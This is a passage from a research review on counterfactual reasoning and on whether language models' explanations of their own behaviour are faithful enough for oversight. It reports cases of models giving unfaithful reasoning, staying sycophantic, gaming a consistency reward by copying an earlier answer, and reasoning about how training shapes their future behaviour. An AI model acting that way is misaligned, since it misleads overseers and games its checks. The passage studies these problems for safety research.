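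Her questions can also take the other two forms. One is a cross-world question, such as "If you had still thought it was a test copy, but had checked it as carefully as a live one, would you have noticed the customer records?" To test the answer, she would have to take the checks from runs with the corrected ticket and insert them into a run with the original ticket. The other form has a conditional in its antecedent, as in "If you would have gone ahead even with a live database, should I take away your access?"

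### With and without the explanation

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a model's explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. In a typical test, the observer, who may be a person or another language model, reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a changed version of the question. The researchers then ask the model the changed question and compare its answer with the prediction.

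A good prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the observer might have guessed right without it. Many researchers therefore have her predict twice, with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

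If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is five points out of a possible 20, or 25%.

### A mistake caused by two names

Most tests of explanations plant a hint in the prompt, so the researchers know in advance what might have swayed the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) investigates odd behaviour that arises without a planted hint. It uses an automated system, CHIVE, which costs about two dollars per investigation. CHIVE sends a model real prompts, mostly from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples 30 new responses to each edited version, and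 measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model then scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one of these cases, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies *max* by a random fraction, rounds down and adds *min*. With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, only one response in 30 was wrong. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

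| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with *max* and *min* | 87% |
| *upper* and *lower* | 57% |
| *range* and *offset* | 20% |
| *a* and *min* | 17% |
| *max* and *offset* | 7% |
| *a* and *b* | 3% |
| Original names, with a comment on what they do | 73% |
| Original function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, and it took both names to produce the error reliably. If Gemma's explanation had cited only the name *max*, it would have passed a simple test, because renaming *max* nearly removes the error. But renaming *min* does too, so leave-one-out credit goes in full to each name even though both are necessary.

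Like the executed counterfactuals used to assign credit, these show only what would usually have happened.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. When Qwen had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, it attributed this to the show having been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 responses. An overseer who trusted the reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference.

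### Three tools for looking inside

Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments into a test for interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal activity. They had an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read one of Gemma's responses and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimate the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points.

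The observer could also use one of three tools, all of which had helped investigators in earlier studies. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features.

None of the tools helped here. The score was the chance that the observer rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 did no better with tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

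The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the edited feature as the cause for only three of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

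In the earlier studies, researchers mostly trained an odd behaviour into the model, such as keeping a secret word. An investigator could then look for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters. The result covers two fairly small models and only tools that read internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter it, because using them would come close to running the experiment.

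An overseer who can rerun the model doesn't need a tool to predict what an edit would do. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a warning about cases that nobody can check by rerunning the model, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

### Models that predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to look at their own responses and answer yes or no when asked whether a certain edit would have changed the behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's score. They also got better at judging whether a planted hint had swayed them, although the training hadn't targeted hints. Earlier training of this kind had generalized only narrowly,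 for example from one format of hint to another.

However, a model can rank claims well and still give poor yes-or-no answers. In one test, users described a dispute and added their own opinion about who was at fault. When this opinion changed the trained 397B model's verdict, the model reported the change only 11% of the time, though it never reported a change that hadn't happened. An overseer could therefore trust a "yes" from this model, but would miss most of the changed verdicts if she also trusted a "no". The trained 8B model caught 82% of the changed verdicts, with 9% false alarms, but its false alarms rose to 53% on exam questions with planted hints.

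Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so the training probably taught them what tends to sway models of this kind rather than how to introspect. That could help an overseer, who could train a separate model to make the predictions instead of having to trust the one under review.

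Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a trained model's explanations with both its current behaviour and the original model's. It reports that the explanations follow the current behaviour, even though the training examples described the original model's.

Free-form explanations worked less well than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write full explanations of their behavior, including edits that would demonstrate the reasons they gave. They showed these explanations to five observer models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations written before training helped none of the observers predict the effects of edits, while those written after training helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest.

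These explanations were specific and confidently stated, but often wrong. Suppose explanations like these lead to the right prediction 65% of the time. Following them makes an observer who would otherwise be right 55% of the time more accurate, but makes one who would otherwise be right 80% of the time less accurate. This matters for oversight because the explanations misled the observers an overseer would prefer to use.

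The trained 8B model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't. This explanation would therefore have given an overseer almost no evidence about whether the opinion had mattered.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026), Hase and Potts trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. A second model read the question, reasoning and answer, and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. The reasoning counted as faithful if this prediction was right.

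The simulator also made a prediction from the answer alone. Hase and Potts weighted the training examples by whether the reasoning helped, meaning only the prediction that used it was right, or hurt, meaning only the other prediction was right. When the reasoning was unfaithful, the model rewrote it to acknowledge the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. The training then made faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely.

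This reward does not discourage a model from following a cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the matter was minor and agreed with her. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would change its answer to fit her view, and agreed with her again. Training left the model as sycophantic as before but made the sycophancy visible to an overseer.

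Hase and Potts scored the simulator by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it caught and the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared. A simulator that catches 49% of influenced answers and clears every uninfluenced one scores 70. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On questions about logical entailment, the share of influenced answers the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

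On general questions, the gain was only about two points. Another model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. This gain is in plain accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure. The reasoning explains only part of the two-point gain. On two of four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without the reasoning. On the other two, the reasoning added 1.5 points before training, and 2.4 and 3 points afterwards.

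It is much easier for a model's reasoning to be honest about a cue than about how the model would answer a related question. The reasoning only has to show whether one known thing made a difference, whereas the answer to a related question can depend on any of the model's beliefs. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of question in either direction.

The training also helped little with cues against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 with cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 with cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that the model handles negation badly. This is striking because every question had only two options, so a cue against one was in effect a cue for the other. Overseers need to know about both kinds of influence, since an agent may act because of one note in a ticket and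 hold back because of another.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on varied, naturally occurring behaviour and saw gains on planted hints, while Hase and Potts trained on hints and saw no gains on general questions. This suggests that varied training data matters, though the two teams also trained different things. Reinforcement learning on counterfactual programs is a third approach.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

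An overseer can also ask the model itself for a counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135. Asked what would have changed the prediction, the model might answer that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. This answer is valid if the model does predict a low risk at 110. But if it would also predict a low risk at 130, the answer is valid but not very informative, because it hides how close the decision was.

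Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on simplified tables of incomes, house prices and heart disease. The tables were small enough to ask each model about every possible case and find the smallest change that would flip its prediction. When the models could change a case as much as they liked, they nearly always flipped their predictions, but with needlessly large changes. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time.

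When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income table, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tables, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B on incomes, 91% of the failed changes also failed under 50 different wordings of the question, so unstable predictions don't explain those failures.

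Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications of them. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas stronger models had no clear advantage in the 2025 experiment.

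The tasks probably account for much of this difference. A model can flip its verdict on a review by replacing "terrible" with "great", but for blood pressure or house size it has to find the threshold where its verdict changes. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. They also included models with as few as a billion parameters, which made an effect of model size easier to detect.

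One prompt told the model to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important but changed the model's own answer less often, so the explanations became more convincing to a human reader and less accurate about the model.

### Why other studies find that explanations help

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and similar cases, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answers for real cases that differed from the originals in one or two features. The explanations made these predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

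For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions, with two models and 28 people as observers. In a later study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used pairs of questions about the same passage of text. The gains vary widely:

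| Study | Questions | Observer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Patients, employees and similar cases | Five models | 4 to 11 |
| Hong and Roth | General knowledge | Weaker model | about 31 |
| Hong and Roth | General knowledge | Stronger model | about 15 |
| Hong and Roth | General knowledge | 28 people | 2 |
| Hong and Roth | Passages, with the model's step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5-mini | 18 to 24 |
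| Hong and Roth | Passages, with an explanation written after the answer | GPT-5-mini | 3 to 4.5 |

Some of these gains have little to do with the model under study. On the passages, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18. Most of the gain therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. In one printed example, the reasoning includes the fact that the text never mentions the office the changed question is about, so the observer could almost copy the answer from it.

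The same is true of the most favourable study. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and about nine tenths of the benefit remained. They take the other tenth as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, but the two results may be compatible, because the remaining tenth is only about one percentage point of accuracy, which a test with around 1,500 claims could easily fail to detect.

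An observer can also ignore the explanation and answer the question herself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a text classifier would label new texts. They chose texts that the classifier got wrong about half the time, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score about 50%. Observers who saw only the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to these scores.

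Category names can be replaced with neutral labels, such as "Class 1", to make an observer use the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that the best "explanation" was then just the name of the hidden category, which doesn't show how the classifier works. A low gain can therefore mean that the observer didn't need the explanation, and a high gain can mean that the explanation gave away the answer.

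On one type of general-knowledge question, Hong and Roth's weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, worse than guessing yes or no at random. The model could apparently decline to guess, and the overall score counted this as a failure. Some of its 31-point gain with explanations may therefore come from declining less often.

The people in this study gained far less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted what the model would say about police officers. More confidence without more accuracy is bad for oversight, because an overseer who feels surer sees less reason to check.

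Chance variation in a model's answers also lowers scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, since the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. Mayne and colleagues, who took one answer per question, estimated that even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. The actual figure was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. CHIVE avoids the problem by comparing rates over 30 responses.

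The positive studies and CHIVE differ most in what the models had to explain. A model that predicts heart disease can name age and chest pain as its reasons, and an observer can apply them to the next patient. CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour, and a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is unlikely to know that the names misled it. Overseers mostly want explanations when something unexpected happens, so CHIVE's negative result is probably the better guide for them. But its self-explanation tests used only two Qwen models, and the newest models may do better.

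### Two-step questions about a model's own behaviour

None of these studies tests a nested question about what the model itself would have done. Each of CHIVE's claims concerns a single edit. Mayne and colleagues often changed two features of a case, but they changed both at once, so the question was joint rather than nested. Hase and Potts compared each question with one changed version.

The closest case to a nested counterfactual about the model's behaviour is a type of question in Hong and Roth's first study, such as whether a president would have visited Berlin if France had had a president instead of a king. The observer has to predict how the model would have answered if asked, so one counterfactual sits inside another, but the inner one is about France. The 28 participants found these questions the hardest. They were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, when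 guessing would give 50%. The effect of the explanations is uncertain because there were only 100 predictions in each condition. The study also can't show whether the nesting caused the difficulty.

An overseer might not welcome every use of this skill. A model that can work out how it would behave under other conditions can also reason about how training would respond to what it does now. Apollo Research reported this kind of reasoning in October 2026 in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

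CHIVE would need only a modest extension to test the question about the live database. Its agent can already edit multi-turn conversations, so it could correct the ticket, wait for the model to ask permission, insert a refusal and sample what happens next. The overseer could then compare the results with what the model told her it would do.

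## How to test nesting separately from other difficulties

A model may get a nested question wrong because of the nesting or for another reason. Nested questions tend to be longer than single counterfactuals and to take more steps. Many also hide a fact, use odd wording or describe situations that conflict with what the model learned in training. A test has to hold all of these factors constant to show that nesting caused the errors.

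### What can pass for a nesting deficit

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get two steps right about 90% of the time and four steps right about 81% of the time. It would then score about nine points lower on a nested question with four steps than on a single counterfactual with two, even if the nesting itself added no difficulty.

Extra steps can lower accuracy by more than this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the earlier turns, the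 models made more errors of their own. It is therefore safer to compare a nested question with another question that has the same number of steps than to correct for the steps with a formula.

The number of steps also matters separately from the amount of text. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, generated logic problems that involve no suppositions and in which every proof must use all the planned steps. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every problem, regardless of the number of steps, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

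Small changes in wording can also affect accuracy. In 161 problems from an older dataset, Juran and colleagues replaced phrases like "something that" with "everything that" without changing the logic. Accuracy rose by seven points for gpt-oss-120b and five for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though it is just possible that either gain was due to chance. They also cite a much larger effect in older models, whose accuracy on a block-stacking puzzle fell from as high as 62.6% to under 5% when the puzzle used unfamiliar names.

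*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) separates nested grammar from surprising content. It uses sentences with relative clauses inside relative clauses, and compares plausible versions with implausible ones that have identical grammar, such as one in which a bicycle orbits an ambulance. The median gap between the versions was 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. On easy questions about the simplest sentences, models that answered without reasoning first did equally well on both versions, so the gap seems to have appeared as the sentences became more complex. If a test used only strange situations, researchers could easily mistake the effect of strange content for difficulty caused by nesting.

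Arithmetic can even change which language model looks better. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), language models trained to answer directly beat those trained to reason when counterfactual questions required averaging over many possibilities. The language models trained to reason did better on questions about small causal models without randomness, where no averaging was needed.

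### Four questions about one night

Asking several questions about the same outage would control for most of these difficulties. No published test seems to do this for nested counterfactuals, so this section proposes one. That night, the alert went out, the engineer checked three times and the outage lasted five minutes. The solver gets the equations and must infer that the fault was two minutes worse than an ordinary one.

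| Form | How long would the outage have lasted if... | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | no alert had gone out? | 10 |
| Stacked | no alert had gone out and, in that case, she had checked twice? | 8 |
| Flattened paraphrase | no alert had gone out and she had checked twice? | 8 |
| Cross-world | the alert had gone out, but she had checked only as often as she would have without one? | 9 |

The stacked question and its paraphrase need the same calculation, so a gap between them would come from the wording.

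The more important comparison is between the flat and cross-world questions. In both, the solver infers how bad the fault was, works out that the engineer would have checked once without an alert, and calculates the outage. For the last step, the alert stays off in the flat question but is turned back on in the cross-world question. A model that does worse on the cross-world question therefore seems to have trouble using a value from one situation in another. The alert is on in the cross-world question so that the solver can't copy the number of checks from the log.

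The stacked question and its paraphrase state the number of checks, so the solver doesn't have to count them. Saying instead that she checked "once at midnight and once at one o'clock" would restore that step. Adding a neutral sentence about the server to the shorter questions could make them as long as the others. Researchers could also ask every question twice, once about an ordinary office and once with invented names, to see whether familiarity matters.

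Each question would have one version that hides how bad the fault was and another that reveals it, like the paired programs of Vashishtha and colleagues. To see whether hidden facts make nesting harder, researchers should compare ratios of accuracy instead of differences. Suppose hiding the fault's severity lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 72% on flat questions and from 70% to 56% on cross-world ones. The model keeps four fifths of its accuracy on both forms, so by this measure hidden facts don't make nesting harder. Comparing differences might suggest that nesting matters less when facts are hidden, because the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

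A program should generate the questions, compute the answers and discard any question that a solver could still answer correctly with one of the suppositions removed. This adapts a rule from Juran and colleagues, who count a step as required only if every proof uses it. By that standard, problems labelled as five steps deep in one popular dataset contain only about two required steps. The adapted rule would discard the CounterBench question in which Chen and colleagues stack two suppositions, because either one alone gives the right answer.

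### What a wrong answer reveals

Because the answers are numbers, a wrong one often indicates what went wrong:

| Mistake | Stacked (correct: 8) | Cross-world (correct: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped abduction and assumed an ordinary fault | 6 | 7 |
| Ignored the inner supposition, about the checks | 10 | 5 |
| Ignored the outer supposition, about the alert | 7 | 10 |

An answer of 7 to the stacked question could also come from an arithmetic slip. But a slip should produce 9 about as often as 7, and none of these mistakes leads to 9. If a model often answers 7 and hardly ever 9, it is probably leaving the alert on.

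Two mistakes can cancel out. A solver who assumes an ordinary fault and also ignores the two checks gets 10 − 2 = 8 on the stacked question, which is correct. The program should therefore choose numbers that make the mistakes distinguishable from the answers. If the fault were six minutes worse than usual instead of two, the correct answer would be 12, but this pair of mistakes would still give 8. Every combination of the three mistakes would then give a different answer on both questions.

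### Nested beliefs and nested assumptions

The closest existing test uses beliefs instead of suppositions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched someone move the cake, and each knows that the others were watching, the solver can answer from that one event without keeping the four points of view apart. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only three of the 120 questions with four layers of belief depend on a separate event for each layer.

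You et al. wrote new questions whose answers depend on a separate event for each layer of nesting, along with control questions that sound just as nested but can be answered in an easier way. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other leading models averaged 73.5% with one layer and 20.0% with four.

With four layers of nesting, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's mistakes and 50% of Qwen3-32B's would have been correct answers to a shorter version of the question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. You et al. then blocked the models' access to individual paragraphs of the story. For most of these mistakes, the paragraph that determines the answer to the shorter question had the largest effect on the model's answer, while the one that determines the answer to the full question had almost none. This is good evidence that the models were answering the shorter question,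 at least for beliefs.

The design doesn't fully isolate nesting, because each extra layer also adds an event to keep track of. The control questions help separate these two difficulties. Gemma and Qwen did clearly better on them than on the nested questions with two to four layers, but most of the leading models did badly on both kinds at four layers. For those models, the low scores don't show that the separate events were the problem.

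Formal proofs nest suppositions more literally. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes a subproof as a block of reasoning that temporarily assumes a statement. To prove "if A, then (if B, then C)", a solver assumes A in one block, assumes B in a second block inside it, and derives C there.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to check such proofs and find the first error in any that were wrong. On 300 proofs averaging 31 lines, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94%. They then gave four models 50 much harder proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with subproofs averaging 5.3 levels deep. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%, each with a margin of error of 13 points. Since 41 of the 50 proofs were correct, always answering "correct" would have scored 82%.

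The hard proofs were about 27 times as long as the others, so the drop could come from length, nesting or both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou leave the effect of nesting depth to future work. A matched test would compare proofs of equal length, some with deeply nested subproofs and others with the same number of subproofs arranged side by side.

Even that would not test counterfactual nesting, because an assumption in a proof only adds to the premises the solver already has. In a counterfactual, a second supposition about the number of checks can replace the first, whereas in a proof it would contradict it. The solver can always merge nested assumptions in this kind of proof into one list, so deep proofs mainly test whether a model remembers which assumptions still apply.

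### How many questions, and how to ask them

Suppose a model gets 85% of flat questions right and 80% of cross-world ones. Researchers who use different outages for the two forms need about 900 questions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They need fewer if they ask both forms about the same outages, because an outage with awkward numbers tends to be hard in both. If the model gets exactly one of the two questions right for 15% of outages, about 470 pairs are enough.

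The outages also need to differ in more than names and numbers. The test set from You et al. has 200 questions for each number of layers, but they come from only ten plots. If one plot is easy, 20 of the 200 questions are easy. To avoid this, the outage test would need many different sets of equations.

Models should answer both with and without written reasoning, because some fail at long calculations only when they can't write anything down. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests this with functions that use other functions. For example, if lamp(x) is x + 2, door(x) is lamp(x) + 3, and bell(x) is door(x) + 1, then bell(4) is 10. The model must give that answer in at most eight tokens, which leaves no room for working. With chains of eight functions, the two methods of asking gave different results for four models, and all four did better when asked for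 one function at a time than for several at once.

Extended reasoning also roughly tripled the four leading models' average score on nested-belief questions with four layers, to 60.5%. If a model does worse on cross-world questions than on flat ones only when it has to answer immediately, it can combine the two situations but needs to write down the intermediate results.

The questions should ask for a number instead of offering a list of options. When You et al. added seven options to their questions, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. Options can help a model rule out wrong answers and would also hide the diagnostic mistakes.

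Comparing models with people requires equal conditions. You et al. tested 20 people, who answered 6.7% of the four-layer questions and 41.7% of the matching controls correctly. But the participants couldn't reread the stories, so part of their difficulty was probably memory. In the outage test, people should keep the text in front of them, and have pen and paper when the model can write out its reasoning. The gap between scores on flat and cross-world questions would be more useful than total scores, since someone who is bad at arithmetic will do worse on both.

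### Changing a question and changing it back

All of these tests need an answer key. In *Better Think Thrice* (February 2026), Victoria Lin and colleagues propose one that doesn't, which they call double counterfactual consistency. It has three steps, usually within a single response:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It makes up a change to the question and answers the changed version.
3. It makes up another change that undoes the first, and answers again.

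The model passes if its third answer matches its first. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered that the shop sold 25 OLED sets. It then added a hypothetical promotion that raised smart TV sales by five without changing the total, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion from the scenario, it got 25 again.

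Lin and colleagues tested six small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on school word problems (GSM8K), short Python functions (CruxEval) and competition mathematics (MATH). Most models were accurate more often than they were consistent on the word problems, while the reverse was generally true on the Python functions. Accuracy and consistency were both low on the competition problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized many of the word problems and could answer them without being able to reason about changes.

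One of their printed examples suggests that some of the inconsistency may instead come from careless rewriting. Sophie has 62 toys, and the task is to find how many are bouncy balls. Phi-4 correctly answered 14, then raised the total to 70 and got 22. To undo this change, it put the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six. This gave 16, which is the right answer to the question it had written but not to the original. Using a program to supply both changes would rule out this kind of error.

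A consistent model can also be wrong every time. For example, a solver who always assumes an ordinary fault says the outage would have lasted eight minutes without an alert, when the right answer is ten. If she then supposes that the engineer checked twice, she says six instead of eight. When she takes this back, she returns to eight and passes the test. A solver who ignored every change would also pass, by answering five all three times. The test never checks the middle answer, which is the only one that depends on the second change.

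Lin and colleagues see it as an advantage that a model can pass with a wrong answer, because this separates accuracy from causal reasoning. But a solver that ignores every change can also pass, and it does no causal reasoning. The test also measures nesting poorly. Its third question stacks one supposition on another, but the two cancel out, so a solver can drop both and answer the original question.

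Consistency can still be useful for filtering answers. Lin and colleagues had models retry until their first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. They tested this on problems altered with *RE-IMAGINE*, a tool that changes benchmark questions by program. On word problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail, retrying generally improved accuracy over asking directly or showing two worked examples. The Qwen models were an exception when the added detail was irrelevant, apparently because worked examples disrupted their usual reasoning, and they improved when the prompt gave only instructions. On altered Python problems, the method helped the Llama models and hurt the others. It made little or no difference on the original word problems.

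These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from checking consistency, because the other methods got only one attempt. A fairer comparison would sample several ordinary answers and take the most common one.

Lin and colleagues also used consistency as a training reward, which improved accuracy on the altered word problems slightly more than filtering did. But the model can see its first answer when it writes the third, so it can learn to repeat that answer. After five rounds of training, Llama 3.2 3B was given a problem in which Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise his age counts as zero. The correct answer is zero, but the model answered 55. Its reasoning in the third step called for a random number, yet it answered 55 again and passed the consistency check.

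Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early. For applications where copying would do more harm, they suggest generating the three steps separately, so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third.

With an answer key, researchers could instead undo only part of the change. In the outage example, the model would first suppose that no alert had gone out (ten minutes), then that in that case the engineer had checked twice (eight minutes). It would then drop the first supposition but keep the second (seven minutes). All three answers differ, so the model couldn't succeed by copying an earlier one and would have to track which supposition still holds.

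## Improving counterfactual reasoning by prompting and training

A developer could use the wrong answers in the proposed outage test to work out what to fix. A model that doesn't know how to approach a nested question may only need instructions, while one that knows the method but makes mistakes applying it may need training or a calculator. Researchers have tried these remedies mostly on single counterfactuals.

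### Putting the procedure in the prompt

CausalCoT, the prompt Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced with CLadder, has six steps. The model draws the causal graph, names the type of question, writes the question in symbols, collects the numbers given, derives a formula for the answer, and calculates. These steps suit CLadder, where most questions are about probabilities. A CounterBench question has only a chain of events that either happen or don't, and models mostly make mistakes while following the chain.

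Chen and colleagues designed CoIn for such chains. The model first extracts the events and the rules that connect them. It then works out what must have been true before the change (abduction), makes the change (intervention), and reapplies the rules to find the new outcome (prediction). Finally, it checks its work, and if something doesn't fit, it backtracks and tries again. The check could catch mistakes like the one with "not Druk causes Plog", because comparing the conclusion with the original rule would show that Plog should have happened.

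Most models got about 50% of CounterBench right with a plain prompt, and the better ones got about 90% right with CoIn. But CausalCoT had already closed much of that gap for the best models. Compared with CausalCoT, CoIn raised GPT-4o's score by 19.6 points on basic questions, 9.2 on joint ones and only 6.8 on nested ones.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from the procedure, because the CoIn prompt also contains a worked example. CounterBench never defines its shorthand, so an example could help just by showing that "Blaf causes Ziklo" means Ziklo happens exactly when Blaf does. Testing a prompt with the same example but no procedure would separate the two effects. A high score with CoIn shows that a model can follow a method it was given, but an overseer may need a model that recognises for itself when a question calls for abduction.

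Describing a method in the prompt doesn't always help, either. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models questions about randomly generated networks of ten two-valued variables. One way to answer the counterfactual questions is to use a twin network, which has two copies of every variable, one for what happened and one for the imagined case. Both copies depend on the same hidden background, so the solver can infer the background from the first copy and use it to predict the outcome in the second. Adding hints about this method to the prompt barely changed accuracy.

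The difference probably lies in the calculation, since instructions help little if the model can't carry them out. A CounterBench chain takes a handful of yes-or-no steps, whereas the twin network requires long sums of products of probabilities, and Lu and colleagues accepted only answers within 0.01 of the correct distribution.

CoIn would also need changes to handle a cross-world question. The model would have to follow the steps for the inner supposition, write down the value it needs (for example, one check), return to the actual background, and start again with that value fixed. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt.

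### Learning from short programs

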